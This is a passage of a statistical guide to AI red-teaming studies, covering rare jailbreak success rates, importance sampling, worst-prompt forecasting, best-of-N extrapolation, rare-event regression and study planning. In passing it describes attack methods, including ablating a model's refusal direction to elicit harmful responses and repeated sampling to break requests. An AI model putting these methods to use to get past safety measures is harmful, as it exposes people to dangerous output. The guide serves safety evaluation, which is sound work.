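Each prompt's success probability is an even finer outcome. Suppose these probabilities average 1%, typically differ from the median by a factor of about 4.5, and have logarithms that correlate at 0.3 with prompt length. If the logarithms and lengths are jointly normal and the team runs each prompt once, length has an AUC of about 0.62. Detecting this relationship with 80% power takes 42 successes, or about 4,200 prompts. If the team knew every prompt's probability, 85 prompts would be enough.

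Estimating these probabilities by counting successes takes many attempts. The median prompt in this example succeeds about once in 300 attempts, so running each of the 85 prompts 1,000 times would take 85,000 attempts and give only rough estimates. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) sent 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five open-weight models and drew 10,000 responses per request. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful response to 74% of the requests, but its single most likely response was harmful for only 1.6%. Olmo-3-7B gave at least one harmful response to 18% of the requests, which left the other 82% tied at zero after three million responses.

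A model's token probabilities can provide an outcome that takes less compute to measure. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) calculated the probability that a model would answer with one particular sentence containing dangerous information. This takes a single pass through the model and can distinguish between prompts that would all fail in a few attempts. However, it misses every other wording of the same information. They also used the probability of a key word given the start of that sentence, which takes just as little compute but assumes that the attacker can write the beginning of the model's answer. The share of sampled responses containing the key word is closer to real success, but it requires repeated sampling.

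### Importance sampling

Importance sampling estimates a small probability by making the event common and then correcting for the change. The researcher draws responses from a less safe version of the model, called the proposal. Each response's weight is its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the proposal. The estimate is the total weight of the harmful responses divided by the number of all responses drawn.

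| Response | Probability, original model | Probability, proposal | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.002 |
| Refusal | 0.999 | 0.5 | 1.998 |

If 50 of 100 responses from the proposal are harmful, the estimate is 50 × 0.002 / 100 = 0.001, which matches the true rate. Its standard error is 10% of its value. Reaching the same precision with the original model would take about 100,000 responses, of which about 100 would be harmful.

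Savings are smaller in practice because harmful responses vary and the proposal may produce some kinds too rarely. Suppose the original model gives two kinds of harmful answer, A and B, each with a probability of 0.0005, and the proposal gives A 49.9% of the time and B only 0.1%. In about 90% of samples of 100 responses, B never appears, and the estimate is around 0.0005, half the true value. In most of the other samples, B appears once, with a weight of 0.5, and the estimate rises to about 0.0055. The estimates average to the correct value over many samples, but the estimate from a single sample is usually too low, and the data give no sign of the error.

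Judge errors can also distort the estimate more than in ordinary sampling. In the table, a refusal has about 1,000 times the weight of a harmful response. If the judge mislabels one refusal as harmful in a sample of 100 responses, the estimate rises from 0.001 to about 0.021.

Early work used very small models. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested transformers with one, two and four layers. They drew random inputs from eight distributions, such as strings of Spanish tokens, and estimated how often a given token would be the model's top choice. They ran the models on about 4.3 billion inputs to find the true probabilities, and chose tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They gave each estimation method about 65,000 model calls, too few for ordinary sampling to be useful.

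Two of the methods use importance sampling. One adjusts each position in the input separately, and the other takes a random walk through whole inputs, so it can find combinations of tokens that matter together. Two other methods fit a distribution to the model's outputs or internal activations and extrapolate into its tail, so they don't need an input that produces the token. The loss was p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, where p is the true probability and q is the estimate, and it is zero for a perfect estimate.

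| Method | Average loss, one layer | Average loss, four layers |
|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.62 |
| Extrapolation from a bell curve | 2.36 | 2.48 |
| Extrapolation from activations | 1.70 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 1.37 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best but was still imprecise. A loss of 1.48 corresponds to an estimate that is too low by a factor of nearly four or too high by a factor of eleven. Wu and Hilton rescaled each method's estimates using the known probabilities of other tokens, which a red team would not have. The results concern single-token outputs and inputs whose tokens are independent, so they may not carry over to whole responses.

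Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to whole responses, with the prompt fixed and the output random:

1. They compared a model's internal activations on harmful and harmless requests to find a direction associated with refusal.
2. They partly removed that direction, which made harmful responses more common.
3. They kept the proposal close to the original by mixing the two models' token probabilities, or by returning to the original model after the first few tokens. A tenth of the requests served to choose the settings.
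4. They drew responses from the proposal, had a judge classify them, and weighted the harmful ones.

Most of the method's estimates from 1,000 responses per request agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary responses. Angell and colleagues report that it needs 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and that 500 can be enough to estimate a probability around 10⁻⁴. At that probability, 500 ordinary responses would include no harmful ones 95% of the time.

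The comparison is least reliable for the rarest outputs, where the method would be most useful. If a request has a 10⁻⁴ chance of producing a harmful response, 10,000 ordinary responses will include no harmful ones 37% of the time, and the comparison excludes requests when this happens. The remaining reference values would average about 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ instead of 10⁻⁴. Some importance-sampling estimates are as low as 5 × 10⁻¹², far too small to check by ordinary sampling.

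There is better evidence that the estimates can identify risky prompts. Angell and colleagues used another model to reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without adding any attack, and the estimated probabilities often changed by several orders of magnitude. They then drew 100 ordinary responses per prompt for a subset of 100 requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful response to 11% of the original requests and to 61% of the rewrites with the highest estimates. A red team could use this design to study which features of the wording affect risk, with the logarithm of the estimated probability as the outcome and the rewrites of each request as one cluster. The design requires access to the model's weights, so outside testers could not use it on a closed model.

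### Forecasting the worst of many prompts

Jones and colleagues extrapolate from a small set of prompts to a much larger one. They give a prompt with success probability p the score ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Extreme-value theory, the study of maxima in large samples, suggests that for high scores the logarithm of the share of prompts above ψ often falls along a straight line:

ln(share above ψ) = c − dψ

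They estimate c and d from the ten highest scores. Among n prompts, the worst should be near the level that a share of 1/n exceeds, so setting the share to 1/n gives

ψ(n) = (c + ln n)/d

Each tenfold increase in n therefore multiplies −ln p by the same factor. Suppose that in a sample of 1,000 prompts, one in 100 has a success probability above 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4, as n rises from 100 to 1,000. If it keeps falling by a third with each tenfold increase, the worst of 10,000 prompts should succeed about 0.2% of the time and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7%.

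To test such forecasts, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological topics and measured the model's probability of producing one fixed sentence. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 for a baseline that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, so the rest must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The share within a factor of ten was 86% for forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000. Forecasts that are too low make a model look safer than it is, and this happened 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline.

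The line depends on only ten prompts and may not stay straight beyond them. The method also assumes that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, which is doubtful when attackers learn from their failures.

### Forecasting success over more attempts

A method called SABER extrapolates over attempts instead of prompts. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that success probabilities vary between requests according to a beta distribution with parameters a and b. The share of requests broken within N attempts is then approximately

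1 − [Γ(a + b)/Γ(b)] × N⁻ᵃ

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The parameter a controls how fast the share of unbroken requests falls. Feng and colleagues usually replace the first factor with a measurement. If a share S of requests has broken within n attempts, the forecast for N attempts is

1 − (1 − S) × (n/N)ᵃ

For example, if 60% of requests break within 100 attempts and a is 0.4, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 84%.

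In a test on 159 harmful requests with three attack methods, two target models and two judges, forecasts of attack success over 1,000 attempts, based on 100 attempts per request, missed by an average of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method that treated each request's measured success rate as its true rate missed by 12.04 points. Its forecasts were usually too low because it assumed that requests with no successes in 100 attempts would never succeed.

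In these tests, 72% to 100% of requests broke within 1,000 attempts, so the errors may not be as small for well-defended systems. With a mean success rate of 1% and a + b equal to 50, as in the earlier example of group-level correlation, 9% of requests would break within 10 attempts and 78% within 1,000. The forecast from 10 attempts would be too high, at 91%, because the approximation is accurate only when n is large compared with b. Feng and colleagues give a correction that adds b + (a − 1)/2 to both n and N, which lowers the forecast to 78% if a and b are known.

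The running example can't be used for such a forecast because it has only one attempt per prompt, which is enough to estimate the average success rate but not how the rate varies between prompts. An average of 1% could mean that every prompt has a 1% chance per attempt, in which case 63% would succeed at least once in 100 attempts, or that 1% of prompts always work and the rest never do, in which case the share would stay at 1%. Feng and colleagues' simulations suggest that making a few attempts on many prompts is a good compromise. With 10,000 attempts in total and a true a of 0.4, they got the most precise estimate of a from about 10 attempts on each of 1,000 prompts.

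The beta distribution may also be the wrong model. It fitted nine of the 12 combinations, and Feng and colleagues attribute the other three to borderline results or too many requests with success rates near 0 or 1. Under a beta distribution, every request has some chance of success, so the forecast always approaches 100% as attempts increase. In Anthropic's coding test, 27 of the 40 scenarios had no successful attack in 200 attempts. A fitted curve would predict that attacks eventually succeed in all of them, even if some are impossible to break.

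### Regression for rare outcomes

Logistic regression models the log-odds of success, ln(p/(1 − p)), as an intercept plus a slope for each predictor. Unlike a simple rank correlation, it can adjust for several predictors at once, but it can fail when there are few successes. In the role-play example, four of the 200 role-play prompts succeeded and none of the other 200 did. The best-fitting success rate without role-play is zero, so the estimated odds ratio (the odds of success with role-play divided by the odds without it) is infinite. This problem, called separation, also arises if the four longest prompts are the only successes, because a steeper slope for prompt length always fits better. Software often returns a huge slope with an even larger standard error, so a strong pattern can look like no evidence.

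David Firth's *Bias Reduction of Maximum Likelihood Estimates* (1993) keeps the estimate finite by multiplying the likelihood by a penalty that approaches zero as the slope becomes extreme. With one yes-or-no predictor, the penalty has the same effect as adding half an attempt to each cell of the table. The role-play group then has 4.5 successes and 196.5 failures, and the other group has 0.5 and 200.5. The odds ratio is (4.5/196.5)/(0.5/200.5), or 9.2, with an approximate 95% interval from 0.5 to 170.

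That estimate depends heavily on the half added to each cell. Adding 0.1 instead would give an odds ratio of 42, and adding 1 would give 5.1. The mathematical justification for Firth's choice is that it removes the largest part of the small-sample bias in the slope. But it also pulls predicted success rates toward 50%. In this example, the average prediction is 1.24%, although only 1% of attempts succeeded.

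Gary King and Langche Zeng's *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* (2001) gives a correction for a related bias. When successes are rare, ordinary logistic regression tends to underestimate the intercept and therefore the probability of success. With no predictors, the bias in the intercept is about (p − 0.5)/(np(1 − p)), where n is the number of attempts and p is the probability of success. For 400 attempts with a 1% success rate, the bias is −0.12, which lowers the estimated odds of success by about 12%. The correction starts from the ordinary estimates, so it cannot be used when those are infinite.

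King and Zeng also correct regressions fitted to all the successes and a sample of the failures. Sampling the failures at random leaves the slopes valid but makes the intercept too high. With five sampled failures per success and a true success rate of 1%, the researcher subtracts ln(99/5), or about 3.0, from the intercept.

### What a prior adds to four successes

Bayesian regression adds information through an explicit prior, a distribution of plausible slopes chosen before seeing the data. The next table shows results for prompt length in the running example under priors centered on zero. The odds ratios compare prompts whose length ranks differ by one standard deviation, about 115 places. The last column shows what the results would be if the same pattern held in a study 100 times as large.

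| Standard deviation of the prior | Odds ratio, 4 successes | Odds ratio, 400 successes |
|---|---|---|
| No prior | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 2 | 4.7 | 6.5 |
| 1 | 3.1 | 6.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 6.1 |

With four successes, the choice of prior can change the estimated odds ratio from 4.7 to 1.9. A skeptical prior protects against exaggerated estimates, but a report based on so few successes should show results under several priors. An earlier test against a weaker model is a better basis for the prior than the software's default.

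A hierarchical model estimates part of the prior from the data. It treats the success rates of different prompts or models as draws from a common distribution, estimates that distribution, and pulls each rate toward the average. Rates based on few attempts move the most. Suppose the common distribution is the beta distribution with a mean of 1% and a + b equal to 50. It then counts as much as 50 extra attempts containing half a success:

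| Successes / attempts | Measured rate | Hierarchical estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 / 100 | 0% | 0.33% |
| 0 / 1,000 | 0% | 0.05% |
| 4 / 100 | 4% | 3.0% |

The two models with no successes no longer tie, but only because one received more attempts. Correlating these estimates with a predictor could therefore bring back the budget artifact, in which the number of attempts creates the association. Including the predictor in the hierarchical model is safer because the model then estimates the predictor's slope while accounting for the number of attempts behind each rate. *HiBayES* (2025), a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, provides hierarchical models for AI evaluations.

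Sharing information between systems can also hide a real improvement. If one system has a defense that works in an entirely new way, the other systems are poor evidence about it, but its estimate is still pulled toward theirs. With only a handful of models, it is hard to estimate how much their true rates vary, so the result also depends on the prior for that variation.

### Does a substitute outcome predict real success?

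A common objection to graded scores and token probabilities is that a predictor of the substitute outcome need not predict real success. Longer prompts might, for example, produce longer partial answers without making a fully harmful answer more likely. The objection is sound even when the substitute is quite good. If r₁ is the correlation between the predictor and the substitute, and r₂ the correlation between the substitute and the real success probability, the correlation between the predictor and the real probability can be anywhere in the range

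r₁r₂ ± √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))

With r₁ = 0.5 and r₂ = 0.8, this range runs from −0.12 to 0.92. A positive association with the substitute guarantees a positive association with real success only if r₁² + r₂² is greater than 1.

Jones and colleagues partly checked their substitute by sampling 100 to 500 responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 prompts and measuring how often the key word appeared. The highest probabilities often followed the expected line, and forecasts of the worst prompt missed by an average of only 0.17 orders of magnitude. This supports using the forecasting method with a more realistic outcome, but it does not establish that the prompts most likely to produce the fixed sentence are also the most likely to produce useful instructions. Angell and colleagues' test of rewrites is more direct because it compares estimates with sampled responses to the same prompts.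 But it uses the same automated judge for both, so it cannot show whether the judge classifies harm as a person would.

A proper check needs the predictor, the substitute and confirmed real successes for the same prompts. On a well-defended system, a team can find more successes by sampling heavily from prompts with high substitute scores. If the overall success rate is 1% and the top tenth of prompts by substitute score produces half of all successes, the rate is 5% in that tenth and 0.56% elsewhere. With 300 attempts on different prompts in each group, the team should see about 15 successes in the top tenth and two in the rest, and would detect the difference about 90% of the time.

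That would show that the substitute predicts success, but the team also needs to know whether it measures the effect of length correctly. The team can check this by comparing long and short prompts with similar substitute scores. If the long prompts have a lower real success rate, the substitute exaggerates the benefit of length. This comparison needs about as many real successes as any other association study, so a team will often have to run it on a weaker model and assume that the substitute works the same way on the stronger one.

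## Planning a study and checking a reported association

With a short calculation beforehand, the team in the running example would have known that 400 attempts at a success rate near 1% yield about four successes, too few to detect an association much weaker than an AUC of 0.91. Readers can use the same calculation to judge how much to trust a published coefficient.

### Six decisions before the first attempt

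1. Name the question and the independent unit. A usable question is: among prompts like these, each run once against this system, do longer ones succeed more often? The unit is then the prompt, and 2,000 attempts are worth most as 2,000 different prompts. Suppose the team instead ran 200 prompts ten times each, and repeated runs agreed as often as the reruns in the Gray Swan competition suggest (an ICC of about 0.5). For a question about length, those 2,000 attempts would be worth only about 360.

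2. Fix the smallest AUC worth detecting, which is the weakest association that would change what the team does. Suppose length follows a bell curve with the same spread among successes and failures, and a filter blocks the longest tenth of the prompts that would fail anyway. It would stop 18% of successful attacks at an AUC of 0.6, 29% at 0.7 and 46% at 0.8. A defender who would accept the filter only if it stopped about 30% of them should plan for 0.7. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), which concerns studies of how much AI helps people do harm, also starts from the smallest effect of safety concern but asks for 95% power. For an AUC of 0.7, that raises the requirement from 17 successes to about 27.

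3. Guess the success rate from a pilot, and carry both ends of its interval through the plan. If the 400-attempt study were the pilot, its interval of 0.27% to 2.54% would mean anything from 5 to 51 successes in 2,000 attempts. With 5 successes the team could detect only an AUC of about 0.86 or more, and with 51 it could detect 0.61.

4. Convert the AUC into successes, attempts and judging cost. The number of successes is about 2.62/(2A − 1)², and dividing it by the success rate gives the average number of attempts. The judging cost includes people's time, since someone has to read every recorded success and a random sample of the recorded failures. Two people who each spend three minutes on 500 responses will need 50 hours between them.

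5. Fix the predictors and the stopping rule. The team names one main predictor, says how it will measure it (words, characters or tokens), and lists the others as exploratory.

6. Decide what to report if successes fall short. A team that planned for 17 and got six should still publish the rate with its interval, the AUC with its interval, and a description of the six attacks. It should not go looking for a predictor that happens to be significant.

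The fifth decision is the easiest to get wrong, because red teamers usually adjust their prompts as they learn. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) separates precision-based rules, which end sampling once an estimate is accurate enough, from inference-based rules, which end it once the evidence favors one hypothesis. Stopping at a set number of successes is a precision-based rule, since that number determines the relative precision of the success rate. The framework assumes a well-defined population of test items and a model whose behavior does not change. Choosing each prompt based on earlier results breaks the first assumption, which is another reason to write the prompts beforehand and run them in random order.

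A public registration protects these decisions from later revision. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes that researchers register an analysis before they know which model they will use to confirm it. Its template covers the prompts, the decoding settings, the formula for the outcome, the statistical tests, the number of items, and a rule precise enough that an outsider can tell whether a newly released model qualifies. This suits red teams, who often find a pattern on one model and want to know whether it holds on the next. But the next model will often resist more attacks, so a red team should register a target number of successes as well as a number of items.

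### What 2,000 attempts can answer

Suppose a team can run 2,000 attempts, each with a different prompt. The table shows what to expect at three success rates. The interval is calculated from the expected number of successes.

| Success rate | Expected successes | 95% interval for the rate | Smallest AUC detectable with 80% power | Spearman ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 4.1% to 6.0% | 0.58 | 0.38 |
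| 1% | 20 | 0.65% to 1.5% | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| 0.1% | 2 | 0.03% to 0.36% | None | 0.055 |

At a 5% success rate, the team can answer most of the questions it is likely to ask. It can measure the rate to within about a fifth of its value and detect fairly weak predictors. Even with a Bonferroni correction for 12 predictors, it can detect an AUC of 0.61. Or it can split the budget between two systems, with 1,000 attempts against each, and detect a halving of the rate.

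At a 1% success rate, the budget is enough to test one main predictor with an AUC of about 0.7. The team has roughly a 90% chance of getting at least 15 successes, which would let it detect an AUC of 0.71. Testing 12 predictors would raise the smallest detectable AUC with 20 successes to 0.74. Comparing two systems would be nearly useless, because with 1,000 attempts against each, the team could reliably detect only a reduction of about 90% in the success rate.

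At a 0.1% success rate, a study of predictors isn't worth running with a budget of 2,000 attempts. The standard error of Spearman's coefficient is about 1/√2,000 at any success rate, so 80% power requires a true coefficient of 0.063, but even a perfect predictor reaches only 0.055. An exact test can still detect a nearly perfect predictor, but with two successes the estimated AUC must be at least 0.89 to be significant. A team that wants to know what predicts success should use a weaker model, choose an outcome that occurs more often, or fund about 17,000 attempts.

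A study with few or no successes can still provide some evidence about the rate. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures the evidence in a result by a likelihood ratio, the probability of the result at a higher rate divided by its probability at a lower one. For no successes in 2,000 attempts and rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is (0.999/0.9995)²⁰⁰⁰, or 0.37, so the result is 2.7 times as likely at the lower rate. One success gives a ratio of 0.74, which slightly favors the lower rate, and two give 1.5, which favors the higher. With 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench set, Kaur finds that a run without successes has a ratio of 0.77 for the same two rates, which is very weak evidence for the lower one.

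The amount of reading does not fall in proportion to the success rate. A judge with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate would record about 109 successes at a true rate of 5%, 38 at 1% and 22 at 0.1%. The successes this judge misses raise the smallest detectable AUC by only about 0.01 in the first two rows of the table.

### The verdict on prompt length

In the running example, prompt length had a Spearman correlation of 0.12 with success, against a ceiling of 0.17, and an AUC of 0.85. The open question is how far to trust that AUC. James Hanley and Barbara McNeil published a formula for its standard error in 1982:

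SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n1 − 1)(Q1 − A²) + (n0 − 1)(Q2 − A²)] / (n1 × n0)

Here n1 and n0 are the numbers of successes and failures. Q1 = A/(2 − A) approximates the chance that two random successes both rank above one random failure, and Q2 = 2A²/(1 + A) approximates the chance that one random success ranks above two random failures. With four successes and 396 failures, the last term makes up 99% of the sum in the square brackets, so the standard error is close to √((Q2 − A²)/n1). Since Q2 − A² is 0.059, the standard error is about 0.12.

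An interval of 1.96 standard errors either side of the AUC of 0.85 runs from 0.61 to 1.09, but an AUC cannot exceed 1. Calculating the interval from the log-odds of the AUC keeps it in range and gives 0.47 to 0.97. The first interval excludes 0.5 and the second includes it, so whether the association looks significant depends only on the scale used.

The result also depends on single prompts. Without the success at rank 395, the correlation falls to 0.09 and the p-value rises to about 0.07, which is about the same as if the judge had wrongly marked that prompt a success. Removing the success at rank 380 has a similar effect, with an exact p-value of 0.06. Removing the one at rank 226, the shortest of the four successful prompts, lowers the exact p-value to 0.002.

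If length was one of 12 predictors the team tested, the Bonferroni correction raises the p-value from 0.017 to about 0.2, or to 0.14 starting from the exact p-value of 0.012. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends reporting both raw and corrected p-values, because a strict correction can hide a real risk. That seems right here, since readers might dismiss length if they saw only 0.2 and would trust the result too much if they saw only 0.017.

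The data do not suggest that unequal effort produced the association, because every prompt was different and was tried once. If people read the four responses, confirm that the attacks succeeded and find no shared template, the association may well be real. But it is not established, and its size is probably exaggerated, because with four successes an AUC above 0.5 had to reach about 0.78 to be significant. Until the association is tested on new data, there is no good reason for the red team to write longer prompts or for the defender to dismiss a length filter.

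The new study should plan for an AUC of 0.7 rather than 0.85. Planning for 0.85 would require only about six successes, which would give about 40% power if the true AUC were 0.7. Planning for 0.7 requires 17 successes. At a success rate of 1%, that takes about 1,700 attempts on average, or 2,300 for a 90% chance of reaching 17. If the true rate is at the bottom of the pilot's interval, 17 successes would take about 6,300 attempts.

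Since the first study predicts a direction, the team may commit in advance to a one-sided test. It then needs about 13 successes, which would take 1,300 attempts on average, or 1,800 for a 90% chance of getting that many. With this test, the team can't claim a finding if shorter prompts succeed more often. Whichever test it uses, the team should analyze the new attempts separately, because adding the original 400 would count the pattern that suggested the hypothesis as evidence for it.

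### Artifacts and associations that are not established

A reported association can fail a check for two reasons, which need different remedies. The first is that the study's method would have produced the coefficient whether or not the predictor mattered, as when the long prompts received 90 attempts each and the short ones received ten. More data of the same kind would make such a result look more certain, so the researchers have to change the design. The second is that the method is sound, but the successes are so few that chance remains a plausible explanation. In that case, the researchers need more data. Neither failure shows that the predictor is unrelated to success.

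| Warning sign | Check | Conclusion if the check fails |
|---|---|---|
| The paper calls a coefficient below 0.2 weak | Compute the ceiling and the AUC | Strength misread: the association may be strong |
| Fewer than about ten successes | Remove each success in turn and use an exact test | Not established |
| Many predictors tested | Adjust the p-value for all of them | Not established |
| Several attempts share a prompt, template or attacker | Reshuffle whole clusters | Not established |
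| No significant association | List the AUCs that the interval includes | Absence not established |
| Unequal budgets, or attempts that stop at a success | Simulate a constant success rate with the actual budgets | Artifact shown, if the simulation gives a similar coefficient |
| No human check of the judge | Read every recorded success and a sample of failures | Artifact shown, if the association disappears with the corrected labels |
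| Successes concentrated in one topic | Ask whether answering those prompts would do any harm | Artifact shown, if most of the answers are harmless |
| Correlation across models | Compare attempts within each model | Claim limited to differences between models |

To run the simulation, the researcher keeps the real number of attempts for each prompt and sets every attempt's chance of success to the study's overall rate. The researcher then simulates the study a few thousand times with the same stopping rule, recalculating the coefficient each time. The attempt budgets are enough to explain a reported coefficient near the middle of the simulated values, but not one far outside their range.

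The check on topics is based on Chouldechova and colleagues' audit of a published set of 160 harmful prompts. They judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten prompts in the "Political Activities" category. Seven were borderline and two were not violations. The study that built the set had reported success rates above 80% for this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the highest of any category. In such data, a political topic would predict success because many of the requests are innocuous, and a judge that correctly detects compliance would not reveal the problem.

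If human reviewers reject one of the judge's four recorded successes and the p-value rises above 0.05, the association is less certain, but it has not been shown to be an artifact of the judge's errors. Showing that requires evidence that the errors are related to the predictor, for example that nearly all the false successes come from long responses.

### What a paper should report

A reader can run most of these checks if a paper gives the following:

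- what counts as a success, what counts as one attempt, and the model's settings, including its system prompt;
- the numbers of attempts, successes and independent units, and how many units had any success;
- an interval for the success rate;
- the attempts allowed per unit and the stopping rule;
- the AUC with its interval and an exact p-value;
- every predictor tested, and which one the researchers chose in advance;
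- how many recorded successes and failures people read, and how many labels they changed;
- the smallest AUC the study could have detected with 80% power.

A few sentences are enough to report the numbers for the running example. Four of 400 different prompts succeeded, with one attempt per prompt (1.0%, with an interval of 0.27% to 2.54%). Length had an AUC of 0.85 (interval 0.47 to 0.97), with an exact p-value of 0.012, or 0.14 after correction for 12 predictors. The study had 80% power only for an AUC of about 0.91. Publishing the data for each attempt is even better, because readers can then recalculate everything.

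Current guidance on comparing attack success rates covers the first half of this list better than the second. Chouldechova and colleagues make four recommendations: define what the study measures, compare only quantities that mean the same thing, check that the prompts are harmful, and report the judge's accuracy for each system and attack method. None of the four includes reporting a success count, an interval or a power calculation. They say their main concern is bias and mismeasurement, not only sampling noise. That is a reasonable priority when rates are 40% and 65%, as in their opening example, but at 1% and 0.5%, sampling noise can determine the result of the comparison even if the measurement is perfect.

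Nguyen, Menon and colleagues ask for more detail on procedure, including response limits, stopping rules and the exact version of the judge. They also want a baseline of unmodified requests with the same number of tries as the attack, because extra tries alone can produce successes. In their own data, according to a language-model judge, none of 50 unmodified requests succeeded against Llama 2 in one response, but half succeeded at least once in 100 responses. They advise treating differences as descriptive unless researchers repeat the complete experiment. Repeating it on the same 50 requests would measure the randomness of the model and the attack, but a correlation with a property of the requests would still depend on which 50 the researchers chose.

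Beyer and colleagues come closest to addressing the statistics, calling for larger datasets and reported uncertainty. They also show that success rates can depend heavily on the settings. One attack on Llama-3.1-8B had success rates from 71% to 85% under reasonable variations in the prompt template, token filter and numerical precision, and 47% without a system message. They suggest reading about 100 examples to check the judge. At a success rate of 1%, a random 100 would contain about one success, so it is better to read the recorded successes first. They acknowledge that small studies need few resources and can reveal a large effect. This case for small studies also holds when successes are rare, provided the paper states the smallest effect the study could detect.

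Official guidance mentions statistical power, but not for red teaming. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from a network that includes the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, recommends power analysis and balancing statistical power against budget. It also recommends validating automated scores against human judgments on a representative sample. Its scope excludes adversarial testing and the interpretation of results. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announces a draft from NIST, the US standards agency, that covers only automated benchmarks. NIST expects to write guidelines for other kinds of evaluation later.

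Some recent papers already do part of this. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of jailbreak defenses, uses Wilson intervals because several of its rates are near 0 or 1, and three people checked a subset of the judge's labels. Ordinary practice falls well short of this. For *Evaluation Cards* (2026), Reuel, Chim and colleagues examined about 100,000 published results from AI evaluations of all kinds, covering 5,816 models. They found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result. Their reporting framework includes preregistration and pilot runs, but their public tool leaves such decisions to separate documents, because published results rarely record them.
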